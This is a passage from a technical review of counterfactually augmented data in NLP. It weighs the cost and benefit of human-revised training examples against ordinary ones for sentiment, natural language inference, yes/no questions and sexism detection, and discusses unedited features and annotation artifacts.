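A comparison at equal cost would have needed many more originals. One revision of each of the 1,707 training reviews costs about $1,110, and the two per review the researchers collected cost about $2,220. At $0.15 per label, those amounts would pay for 7,400 to 14,800 additional reviews, or roughly 9,000 to 16,500 originals in total.

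The researchers trained models on 19,000 originals, somewhat more than this estimate. BERT then classified 93.2 percent of original reviews and 88.3 percent of revised ones correctly, compared with 88.5 and 95.1 percent after training on the 3,400 augmented examples. The Bi-LSTM scored 86.3 and 68.0 percent with the 19,000 originals, compared with 81.5 and 92.0 percent with the augmented data. Training on the larger set of originals thus gave both models higher accuracy on original reviews but lower accuracy on revised ones.

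The paper doesn't report how the models trained on 19,000 originals did on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp, so it doesn't show whether money is better spent on originals or on human revisions for out-of-distribution tests. The *SALAD* results give a reason to doubt that human revisions are the better choice, since randomly altered copies of the originals cost almost nothing and helped slightly more.

*ER-Test* (2022) made a fairer comparison for rationales, testing them against labels at equal annotation time on short film-review texts. Mechanical Turk workers annotated the same 200 texts in each way while the researchers timed them. The researchers then calculated how many annotations of each kind workers could produce in a given number of hours, and added that many to an initial training set of 1,000 examples. The same design would work for revised reviews.

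### A fixed budget for questions

Khashabi and colleagues did take cost into account for their BoolQ questions. They set the cost of a new question at 1 unit and defined the perturbation cost ratio r as the cost of one revised example divided by the cost of one example written from scratch. A cluster of c questions contains one seed and c − 1 edits, so it costs 1 + (c − 1)r units. With a budget of b units, the number of clusters C satisfies

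b = (1 + (c − 1)r)C

The table applies this to a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of four, rounding down to whole clusters. Without edits, the same budget would cover 1,500 separate questions.

| Cost ratio r | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Edited questions | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 1,605 | 2,140 |
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 753 | 2,259 | 3,012 |

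If revising a question costs 0.33 times as much as writing a new one, then producing four versions of each question yields twice as many questions in total for the same budget, but only half as many independent ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from the fourth version of a question compared with a question on a new subject.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on samples bought with this imaginary budget and averaged the results over five random samples. They evaluated it on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited for the contrast sets, 260 yes/no questions from the reading comprehension dataset MultiRC, and the ordinary BoolQ test.

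At a ratio of 0.33, they estimated that the clusters were about 10 percent more effective than separate questions on the expert-edited test and 5 percent more effective on MultiRC. The clusters still had an advantage at 0.6, but the paper is inconsistent about its size. The introduction gives gains of 9 percent on the expert-edited questions and 4.5 percent on MultiRC, while a graph caption gives 3 to 5 percent. At a ratio of 1, clusters and separate questions were roughly equal.

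Another experiment separated the effect of the edits from the effect of more data. When the total was held at 3,700 questions, replacing separate questions with clusters of up to four (a seed question and its edits) made no difference on two of the three tests. When the number of clusters was held at 1,000 and edits were treated as free, accuracy rose steadily as the clusters grew from one question to four. Edits therefore add something to their seeds, but the gain when edits are cheap comes from having more questions rather than from any special value of each edit.

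The results on the complete datasets are more mixed. BoolQ has 9,427 training questions and the clustered dataset has 9,727, so this is roughly a comparison at a ratio of 1. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Trained on BoolQ | Trained on clusters | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 70.3 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Expert-edited BoolQ questions | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary BoolQ questions | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |

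Training on the clusters gave better results on MultiRC, worse results on ordinary BoolQ questions and slightly worse results on the expert-edited ones. The MultiRC gain was only 16 questions. Training on both datasets gave the best results on two of the tests, but used twice as much data.

The case for edits at equal cost therefore depends on the ratio between the cost of a new question and the cost of an edited one, which Khashabi and colleagues only estimated. They paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost $0.60, since they didn't know what BoolQ had cost. BoolQ's creators didn't pay anyone to write its questions, which came from people's Google searches. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold when a collection of questions already exists. The alternative to an edit is then to find and answer another question, much as with reviews.

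### Whether editing is faster than writing

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured how long editing and writing take when the same group of people does both. In the standard method for NLI, an annotator reads a premise and writes three hypotheses from scratch, one for each label. The researchers compared this with two methods that gave annotators text to edit or delete for each hypothesis. One method supplied a copy of the premise, and the other supplied a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers also tried whole paragraphs as premises, and a method in which a second premise restricted what annotators could write.

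The filled-in text did not save time, although the researchers had expected it to by reducing typing. Annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt with every method, or a little over a minute per hypothesis when they wrote three. This suggests a cost ratio of about 1, at which Khashabi and colleagues had found no clear advantage for edits. Annotators may spend most of their time thinking of a sentence that fits the label, which they also have to do when editing.

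The measurement is an imperfect test of the assumed ratio of 0.33, because the annotators were 19 professionals rather than crowd workers and were not revising labelled examples. A copy of the premise is a natural starting point for an entailed sentence but may be a poor one for a neutral sentence. Changing a few words in a yes/no question could well be quicker. For NLI, however, each revised sentence took 4 minutes in the pilot runs of Kaushik and colleagues, about three times as long as these professionals needed to write a hypothesis. The true ratio is unlikely to be 3, because the workers were different, but neither study suggests that editing NLI sentences is quick.

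Bowman and colleagues also tested how useful the data was. They collected 8,500 examples with each method, trained a language model on each set, and then trained copies of that model on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives the average SuperGLUE score for two models and how often RoBERTa predicted the correct NLI label from the hypothesis alone.

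| NLI data | RoBERTa, SuperGLUE | XLNet, SuperGLUE | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.7 | – |
| Written from scratch | 72.2 | 67.7 | 57.9 |
| Edited from the premise | 69.6 | 67.0 | 40.4 |
| Edited from a similar sentence | 70.3 | 67.2 | 45.1 |

Editing considerably reduced the annotation artifacts. When annotators had started from the premise, RoBERTa could predict the label from the hypothesis alone little better than by guessing. But the edited data was less useful for other tasks than freely written data, with scores 1.9 to 2.6 points lower for RoBERTa and 0.5 to 0.7 points lower for XLNet. The researchers suggest that free writing encourages creativity that is valuable in training data, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect.

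This result is more convincing because many annotators used several methods in turn and had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones, which slightly favoured the new methods over writing from scratch. But SuperGLUE measures general usefulness rather than accuracy on NLI pairs from a new source. On pairs from MultiNLI, which do test this, the model trained on hypotheses written from scratch scored 81.5 percent, while the models trained on edited ones scored 79.8 percent (edited from the premise) and 82.6 percent (edited from a similar sentence).

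### Equal numbers of sentence pairs

In their original NLI experiments, Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on ordinary and revised SNLI pairs but not on data from another source. Their results, in percent, compare the effect of adding revisions to the seeds with that of adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Revised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 seeds | 72.2 | 49.6 |
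| The seeds and their revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 64.3 |

The 6,664 revisions raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by 1.3 points, while a similar number of additional ordinary pairs raised it by 5.6. On revised pairs, training on the augmented data worked better than training on 500,000 ordinary examples. As with film reviews, each kind of data helps most on tests of its own kind, so deciding between them requires test data from a third source.

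Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, made this comparison with MultiNLI. Its premises come from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's are descriptions of scenes. They trained RoBERTa-base on three datasets:

- the 8,300 augmented examples of Kaushik's team
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples
- the 1,700 seeds alone

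The researchers drew the ordinary set five times to keep the result from depending on one lucky sample. Small training sets can also give unstable results, so they trained a model 20 times in each round with randomly chosen settings and compared median accuracy on about 20,000 MultiNLI pairs.

Training on the augmented data worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples, though both worked better than training on the seeds alone. Revisions are therefore useful to someone who already has the seeds and can get no other data. Results were also similar on most of the specially constructed tests, but the augmented data did worse on a test involving negation.

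Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how varied the text was, so they counted the distinct words and word sequences in each training set.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary | 8,300 augmented | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The augmented set has about 70 percent as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. The revisions added 21,000 sequences to those in the seeds, about three per revision. The ordinary set has 38,700 more than the seeds, nearly six per additional example. This difference follows from asking for minimal edits, because a revision repeats most of its seed.

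The researchers suggest that variety may explain why the augmented data did better than the seeds alone. Their results can't show this, because almost any additional text brings new word sequences along with whatever else it teaches a model. Variety also can't be all that matters, since the ordinary set had many more distinct sequences but gave similar accuracy on MultiNLI. The revisions may have helped by isolating what determines the label, but only enough to offset their repetition.

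This comparison is also at equal cost only if an edit costs as much as a new example. Each of the 1,666 seeds has four revisions, so if an edit costs r times as much as a new example, the augmented set costs as much as (1 + 4r) × 1,666 ordinary examples. If r is 1, that is about 8,300, the number Huang and colleagues used. If r were 0.33, it would be only about 3,900, and the augmented data might have given better results than that many ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues assume, based on time measurements by Bowman's team, that editing and writing take about equally long, and they conclude that there is no obvious value in paying crowd workers for revisions to use as training data.

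### More data and stronger models

Joshi and He trained models on growing samples of augmented NLI data and on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size, then tested them on MultiNLI. Models trained on the augmented data did better only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the benefit of adding augmented data levelled off because workers kept making the same kinds of edit, while adding ordinary data continued to improve the models.

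In one experiment with 1,400 examples, Joshi and He found that augmented data covering all the kinds of edit they distinguished did better than ordinary data. They point out that this doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Huang's team, which came from a dataset about six times as large. A team with only a few hundred seeds may therefore get more from revisions than one with thousands.

Augmented data did less well on yes/no questions. Joshi and He used the edited BoolQ questions collected by Khashabi's team and found that augmented and ordinary data were about equally good at around 1,000 examples. Performance on MultiRC got worse with more augmented data. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few kinds of edit in the dataset.

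This is hard to reconcile with the 6.2-point MultiRC gain that Khashabi and colleagues reported for their complete clustered dataset. One study used F1 and the other accuracy, because positive and negative answers are not equally common in the test. Chance may also have affected the results, since the test has few questions. The evidence from MultiRC at a cost ratio of 1 is therefore mixed.

The benefit also depends on the model's pretraining. Joshi and He fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on augmented and ordinary SNLI data. RoBERTa had been pretrained on more text than BERT. The table gives their mean accuracy on MultiNLI over five runs, in percent, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

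| Model | Ordinary data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7 (0.3) | 60.2 (1.0) |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 (1.2) | 70.0 (1.1) |

BERT's gain of 0.5 points is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that revisions helped. RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is much larger than that variation. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa improved accuracy by about 10 to 14 points, a far larger effect than the choice of training data had.

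Joshi and He had expected stronger models to benefit less from revised examples. Earlier research had found that larger pretrained models generalise better from rare examples. In an ordinary dataset, a few pairs may show that a number matters to the label, and a few others that a verb does. A model that can learn from so few pairs has less need for edits that isolate these differences, and the edited examples give it less variety than the same number of separate examples would.

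Weaker models do not always benefit from revised examples either. Teney and colleagues found that simply adding edited NLI pairs to the training data of their small networks lowered accuracy on test data from another source. They suggest that the edited sentences were unnatural and so contained few of the easy language cues that such networks rely on.

### Comparisons on newer models

No study published by December 2026 appears to compare human revisions with ordinary examples at equal cost on a current language model. Recent papers usually compare training on original examples alone with training on the same examples plus revisions, so any gain could come from the revisions themselves or from having more data.

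*Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 examples with BERT trained on the same 500 plus their machine-written revisions, which doubles the size of the training set. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of revisions in several languages, also doubles it.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) includes human revisions in such a comparison, and adding them raised accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 77.9 to 92.7 percent. The gain is much larger than in the 2019 experiments, but the starting score was low. BERT had scored 87.4 percent in 2019 with only 1,700 original reviews, so adding reviews of any kind would probably have produced much of the gain. Wang and colleagues call the cost and time of human revisions prohibitive and use cheaper revisions by language models, but they do not test how many ordinary labels the same money would buy.

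Adding revised examples to the full set of originals does not always help. *Macro* (2026) tested this on two multilingual classification tasks where ordinary training had already produced most of the possible improvement. Adding machine-written revisions from one source lowered accuracy on both tasks, by 0.8 and 2.2 percent, while adding those from another source raised it on both.

The closest thing to an equal-size comparison on a newer model uses chatbot answers rather than labelled texts. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse answers to the same 32,000 prompts. Pairs in which a stronger model had revised the worse answer to produce the better one gave better results than pairs of separately generated answers. The number of pairs was equal, but the cost may not have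 been, since one method uses a model to rewrite an answer and the other uses it to choose between two.

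## Features that the editors leave unchanged

Edits that changed every robust feature would teach a model to use all of them and ignore the spurious ones, but people who make minimal changes stop once the label has flipped. In Joshi and He's pizza example, changing only "eating" to "drinking" leaves "two" under both labels. A naive Bayes classifier trained on that pair gives weight only to the verbs. It ignores "two" for the same reason a classifier ignores "horror", which is that the word appears equally often under both labels. It therefore misses the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children, which a classifier trained on ordinary pairs might have caught.

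### When incomplete edits do more harm than good

Joshi and He state a condition for this in their Proposition 1, which uses the linear model described earlier. They divide the robust features into a group that the editors change, with mean yμ₁, and a group that they leave alone, with mean yμ₂. The proposition makes these assumptions:

- Given the label, all features are independent and have a variance of 1.
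- The mean vector of the robust features has length 1, and so does that of the spurious features.
- Each edit moves the first group of robust features to the mean of the opposite class and changes nothing else.
- In the test data, the robust features behave as before, but the spurious ones are noise unrelated to the label.

Let a = ‖μ₁‖² be the edited features' share of the robust features' squared signal. With unlimited data, least-squares regression gives these weights to the edited, unedited and spurious features:

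- complete edits: [μ₁/2, μ₂/2, 0]
- originals only: [μ₁/3, μ₂/3, μₛ/3]
- incomplete edits: [μ₁/(1+a), 0, 0]

A model's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the model trained on complete edits. A model trained only on originals has an error of 1/6. A model trained on incomplete edits has a larger error if *a* is below (1+√13)/6, or about 0.767 (Proposition 1).

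This threshold is too high because the proof in the paper's appendix omits a term. The two groups of robust features are independent once the label is known, but both depend on the label, so they are correlated in the data as a whole. The average product of the unedited and edited features is μ₂μ₁ᵀ, which the proof sets to zero. With that term included, the error of incomplete edits is

1/2 + a/(1+a) − 2a/(1+a) = (1−a) / (2(1+a))

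This is larger than 1/6 when a is below 1/2. Incomplete edits therefore do worse than no edits if they cover less than half of the squared signal, rather than less than about three-quarters.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the neglect of unedited robust features "myopia". They measure it by the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal weights. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, their formulas give a cosine of √a for a classifier trained with incomplete edits and 1/√2 for one trained only on the original examples. The two cosines are equal when a is 1/2.

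If the edited features carry a quarter of the squared signal, the error is 0.30 with incomplete edits and 0.17 with no edits. The table gives the corresponding accuracy in percent, along with results for two other kinds of test data and a more varied set of edits.

| Training data | Spurious features as in training | Spurious features unrelated to label | Spurious features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
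| Originals only | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Every edit changes the same quarter | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Each edit changes one of four quarters, chosen at random | 72.1 | 82.5 | 90.1 |
| Every edit changes all robust features | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The middle column shows the case covered by Proposition 1, where the incomplete edits score about 7 points lower than no edits. They still do better than no edits if the spurious features reverse, so a poor set of edits can help when the original data is misleading enough.

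The third row suggests a remedy, which is to have different editors change different features. Each edit is as small as in the second row, but accuracy in the middle column rises from 69.1 to 82.5 percent. Every robust feature keeps some of its association with the label, while the spurious features lose all of theirs. Regression gives the spurious features a small negative weight to compensate for the unedited robust features that point to the wrong label in revised examples. In this model, incomplete edits reduce accuracy most when they all leave the same features unchanged.

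### Training on one kind of edit

Nobody can list the robust features of real text, so Joshi and He used automatic rules to sort revised examples by perturbation type, the kind of change an edit makes. They distinguished six types:

- replacing words, such as "swimming" with "running"
- inserting words, such as "tall" before "man"
- replacing a phrase, such as "saw" with "had just met"
- changing a number or quantity, such as "many" to "three"
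- adding or removing a negation
- deleting words

For natural language inference (NLI), they trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 revisions of a single type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set contained seeds and revisions of one type. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Training data | Words | Insertions | Phrases | Quantities | Negation | Deletions |
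|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions scored highest on insertions, at 79.3 percent, but only 67.8 percent on word replacements, compared with 75.2 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. It did worst on negation, although that test had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other types of edit, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost any part of a sentence's meaning.

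Some of these losses depend on which training examples the researchers drew. When they repeated the experiment with five different training samples, the model trained on word replacements did better than the model trained on ordinary data on all six tests. The model trained on insertions still scored lower than the one trained on ordinary data, with 71.1 percent against 75.1 on word replacements and 57.8 percent against 66.8 on negation. So the evidence that one kind of edit can teach a model to neglect others is solid for insertions but not for word replacements.

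Models trained only on edited yes/no questions did no better than guessing. Joshi and He therefore kept most of the original BoolQ data and used revisions of a single type for only 683 of the 9,427 training examples.

| Training data | Words | Negation | Phrases | Quantities | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| With word replacements | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
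| With negations | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| With phrase replacements | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

On BoolQ, training on word or phrase replacements raised accuracy on every test. Training on added negations raised accuracy by 8 points on insertions but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on word and phrase replacements, which is little more than the variation between runs. These results show that training on one kind of edit helps most on similar edits, but they are weak evidence that it lowers accuracy on other kinds.

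The large share of ordinary questions may have prevented the harm. Joshi and He tested this with 7,000 NLI examples, of which 10 percent were revisions. The model trained with insertions scored 80.4 percent on word replacements and 77.3 percent on negation, about the same as with ordinary data alone. The linear model accounts for this because, with 6,300 originals and 700 revisions, an unedited feature keeps (6,300 − 700)/7,000, or 80 percent, of its covariance with the label. But a spurious feature also keeps 80 percent, so diluting the edits protects the unedited features but gives up most of the intended benefit.

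### Getting editors to cover more

Of the possible remedies, Joshi and He's analysis most directly supports making the edits more varied. They trained models on 1,400 NLI examples, starting with insertions only and adding one type of edit at a time without increasing the total. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added types. However, they report only one order, which begins with the type that carried over worst in their other experiments. Some of the gain may therefore have come from replacing insertions with more useful edits rather than from variety.

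Joshi and He suggest getting such variety by having a language model fill gaps in different parts of a text and having people label the results. Another option is to allow larger edits, which leave fewer features unchanged. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a program that rewrites film reviews in this way. Training on its rewrites gave better results than training on the human revisions of Kaushik and colleagues in most out-of-distribution tests for sentiment, but the human revisions remained better for classifying other human revisions. A drawback of larger edits is that they keep fewer of the words from which a model could learn what doesn't decide the label.

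A team could also collect several edits of each seed. The NLI data already has four per seed, and Qiu and colleagues trained T5 with their contrastive loss on one to four of them. Average accuracy over five OOD tests rose steadily from 58.6 percent with one edit to 64.5 percent with four. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied edits from the effect of more data.

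Qiu and colleagues point out that four edits per seed did better than 20,000 ordinary examples, which averaged 61.2 percent. Most of that advantage comes from one test, on misleading word overlap, where the edits scored 67.1 percent and the ordinary examples 52.9 percent. On the other four tests the difference was between 0.1 and 1.5 points. Matching a dataset more than twice as large is still a good result, but it doesn't show a broad improvement. Several edits also help only if they change different things, and asking the same person for another edit doesn't guarantee that.

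Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could guide workers while they write, since experts had successfully designed contrast sets for testing. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried this with newly written NLI hypotheses rather than edits. One group of workers wrote without guidance. For a second group, linguists examined the data after each of five weekly rounds, banned the words most closely associated with each label, and paid small bonuses for sentences that met a special requirement, such as relying on background knowledge or using none of the premise's content words. A third group could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

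The guidance made it harder for a model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and it produced harder test examples. After five rounds, a model trained on MultiNLI correctly classified 87 percent of the unguided examples and 82 percent of the guided ones. Training on the guided examples, however, gave no clear improvement on MultiNLI or on a set of deliberately difficult NLI pairs.

Guidance also made the examples more expensive. With the linguists' time counted at $40 an hour, an example cost about $0.38 without guidance, $0.50 with it and $0.60 with the chatroom. The workers in the second group attempted the special requirement in only 28.6 percent of examples, so a stricter scheme might achieve more. Experts might also be more useful when workers are editing examples, because they could ask for changes to numbers or negations that other workers had neglected. But this experiment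 gives no reason to expect gains on new sources, and the same money would have bought 31 percent more unguided examples.

### Core words without their context

Editors can also leave unchanged the context that gives a word its meaning. A sexist message in the data used by Sen and colleagues in 2021 reads "Females should not commentate on sport", and a worker made it non-sexist by changing "Females" to "AI". Because "should not commentate" appears under both labels, only "Females" distinguishes the sexist version. The message is sexist because it both mentions women and calls for their exclusion. A classifier that learns to look only for mentions of women will flag harmless posts about them.

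Sen and colleagues examined this risk in their 2022 study of unintended bias. After training with revisions, BERT flagged more harmless posts from other sources but missed fewer harmful ones (the rates are given earlier).

Those two changes could mean that BERT became more likely to flag posts in general. The sexism results on three tests help to distinguish this from an improvement in recognizing sexism. HateCheck, the collection of short test cases mentioned earlier, includes 509 cases about women. The table gives the percentage of posts that BERT flagged, first after training on originals alone and then after training with revisions.

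| Posts with gender words | Sexist posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Other source | 36 → 67 | 16 → 37 |
| HateCheck, cases about women | 43 → 59 | 32 → 49 |
| Original source | 83 → 91 | 21 → 41 |

On posts from the other source, the gap between the two columns grew from 20 to 30 points, so BERT became better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. On HateCheck the gap stayed at about 10 points, and the revisions only made BERT more likely to flag any mention of women. On the original source the gap shrank from 62 to 50 points. Logistic regression, which cannot use context, flagged 60 percent of the harmless HateCheck cases after training with revisions, up from 32 percent.

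The sexism data is an extreme case because every revision in it is non-sexist, which may explain part of the increase. To test the effect of the edits themselves, Sen and colleagues also trained classifiers on data in which one kind of revision made up a fifth of the examples. On harmless posts from the original source that contained gender words, logistic regression had a false positive rate of 0.35 when trained with direct edits, which target gender words, and 0.23 when trained with indirect ones, such as negation. BERT's rates differed little, at 0.29 and 0.27. On HateCheck, training with direct edits led to high false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech.

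Mixing the two kinds of edits may again help, but not on every measure. In the 2021 study, training on direct edits gave the best F1 score for sexism on a new source, while training on a mixture gave the best score for hate speech. Models trained on the edits that help them detect the most sexism may therefore also raise the most false alarms, which gives a moderator who cares about false alarms more reason to mix than is apparent from the F1 scores.

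Variety can also introduce errors. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues mixed human revisions with revisions by three language models, keeping the amount of training data the same. For detecting sexism, the mixture gave the best average result on data from new sources, but human revisions alone were better for hate speech. They found that many of the machine revisions had not changed the text enough to flip the label, so the mixture contained wrong labels as well as new kinds of edit.

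### Limiting reliance on the edited features

Training on revised film reviews can also make a model neglect context. Fan and colleagues tested a short review that calls a film predictable but praises its style and "even some depth". RoBERTa trained on originals classified the review as positive with 99 percent probability. After training with revisions, it classified the review as negative with 52 percent probability. Fan and colleagues found such errors mainly in sentences where words like "but" and "if" determine how the opinions relate to each other. They attribute the errors to editors replacing words without changing the sentence structure.

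They also suggest that myopia matters less for sentiment than for NLI, because a sentiment label depends on fewer features and an edit can cover most of them. The results in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* only partly fit this. Training with machine-written revisions generally improved accuracy on human-revised examples in SIB200, a topic classification task, and lowered it on English NLI. But revisions in several languages improved NLI results in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, so task difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

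Joshi and He propose changing the training method so that the model relies less on the edited features. The contrastive loss of Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, is one attempt. Fan and colleagues add two other terms to the usual classification loss. The first treats the originals and the revisions as separate environments and penalises the model if scaling its outputs up or down would reduce the loss in either one:

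L_IRM = Σₑ ‖∇_ω Rₑ(ω·M)‖², evaluated at ω = 1

Here M is the model, ω is the scaling factor, and Rₑ is the prediction loss in environment e. The second term penalises differences between a text and its revision in the parts of their internal representations that do not affect the prediction. It is meant to keep the spurious features of the two texts aligned.

The rationale for the first term is that robust features the editors neglected still predict the label in the originals. In the linear model, however, an unedited robust feature points to the wrong label in the revisions, just as a spurious feature does, so comparing the two environments cannot tell them apart. Fan and colleagues show that mixing a classifier trained on originals with one trained on revised data gets closer to the ideal than either alone. In the worked case, where the edits cover a quarter of the squared signal and the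 spurious features become noise, the best mixture reaches 77.5 percent, only 1.5 points above originals alone and 5 points below the varied edits.

In their experiments with human revisions, the two terms together raised BERT's average accuracy on three outside sentiment sources from 88.4 to 90.1 percent, and RoBERTa's from 91.6 to 93.0. On MultiNLI, BERT improved from 63.5 to 64.7 percent and RoBERTa from 71.0 to 72.7. Qiu and colleagues later tested the method as an alternative to their own. It did better than ordinary pooling in five of eight combinations of model and task and worse in three. The largest gain was 2.1 points and the largest loss 4.0, both on NLI.

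## Patterns that the edits themselves add

Editors leave some features of a text unchanged, but they also add new words. If many editors add the same words for the same label, those words become annotation artifacts, like the ones in the original data. Revising a dataset can therefore remove some artifacts and strengthen others. The clearest evidence of both effects comes from natural language inference (NLI).

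### What the edits remove

The revisions removed many of the clues that let a model predict NLI labels from hypotheses alone. Kaushik and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only network that scored 69.0 percent on SNLI after training on all 500,000 original pairs, but 44.0 percent after training on the 8,300 augmented ones. Based on the equal-size comparison described earlier, about 9 points of this drop come from the smaller dataset and the other 16 from the revisions.

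Some clues to the label survive, and they must be in the revised hypotheses. Each seed contributes five pairs to the augmented set. Three have the original hypothesis, once under each label, so a hypothesis-only model learns nothing from them. The other two have revised hypotheses, each with a single label. The network scored 43.2 percent on revised test hypotheses, almost the same as on original ones. This suggests that the workers who revised hypotheses used some of the same label-specific wording as the people who had written SNLI.

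Kaushik and colleagues instead attribute most of the network's remaining advantage over guessing to the original pairs, because the advantage disappeared without them. But removing those pairs also unbalances the labels, since each original hypothesis then appears only with the two labels it did not have at first. The network therefore learns the reverse of the usual artifacts, which could hide the artifacts in the new hypotheses.

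A dataset can contain artifacts even if a hypothesis-only model scores poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme example by making three copies of each SNLI pair, giving each copy a different label, and replacing the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model has to guess on this data, while a model given the premise can read the label from it. Likewise, a hypothesis-only model cannot detect habits in how workers revise premises.

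Feng and colleagues found hidden patterns in the real SNLI data too. BERT's accuracy rose from 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone to 74.6 percent with the last noun of the premise added. With only "camera" from the premise, BERT correctly labelled the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Similar training examples had children smiling at cameras.

A high score is not conclusive either. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes tests with edited contexts that a model seeing only part of the input is bound to fail. Models given the full input mostly passed, so they had learned to use the context even though the dataset often let them ignore it.

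### The words that editors choose

Kaushik and colleagues listed the words that workers most often removed and inserted. To make a positive film review negative, workers often took out "great", "good" and "love" and put in "bad". To make a negative review positive, they took out "bad", "worst" and "waste" and put in "great", "best" and "amazing". These words express opinions, so their frequent use in the edits does not make them spurious.

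Word choice also helps explain why BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3 percent of the time. Naive Bayes and a linear model, which both ignore word order, reached 69.2 and 67.4 percent. Knowing that a review was revised does not by itself reveal its sentiment, because workers edited reviews from positive to negative and from negative to positive, whereas those who revised the sexist messages edited in only one direction.

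Revised NLI pairs are much harder to recognise. BERT scored 64.8 percent on pairs with revised premises and 69.7 percent on pairs with revised hypotheses, while always answering "revised" would score 66.7 percent. One possible reason is that online workers had also written the original hypotheses.

However, revisions that are hard to tell apart from the originals can still contain clues to their new labels. The table gives examples of words that are listed as frequent insertions for only one new label.

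| New label | Inserted in hypotheses | Inserted in premises |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "no", "inside" | "alone", "inside" |
| Neutral | "old", "tall" | "something", "person", "near" |
| Entailment | none | "sleeping", "eating" |

The lists don't give word frequencies, so they show the editors' habits but not how strong those habits are. Some entries are easy to explain. For example, "sleeping" is common in SNLI's contradictory hypotheses, and an editor who has to make such a hypothesis true can put a sleeping person in the premise. The word then appears in both sentences of an entailment pair.

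### Stronger links to negation and word overlap

Joshi and He counted the labels of hypotheses that contain "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was already the most common label for these hypotheses in the seeds, and its share was higher in the augmented data. To see whether this increase affected predictions, they trained one model on augmented data and another on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested both on MultiNLI pairs in which the hypothesis contains a negation word but does not contradict the premise. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

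| Source of the negation | Ordinary training data | Augmented training data |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 57.5 (4.6) | 49.6 (1.5) |
| The hypothesis already contained a negation word | 63.3 (3.8) | 55.7 (4.2) |

Accuracy fell by almost 8 points on both tests, though the exact size of the loss is uncertain because results varied between runs. The second test matters more, because "and false is not true" is such an odd phrase that it could confuse a model for other reasons.

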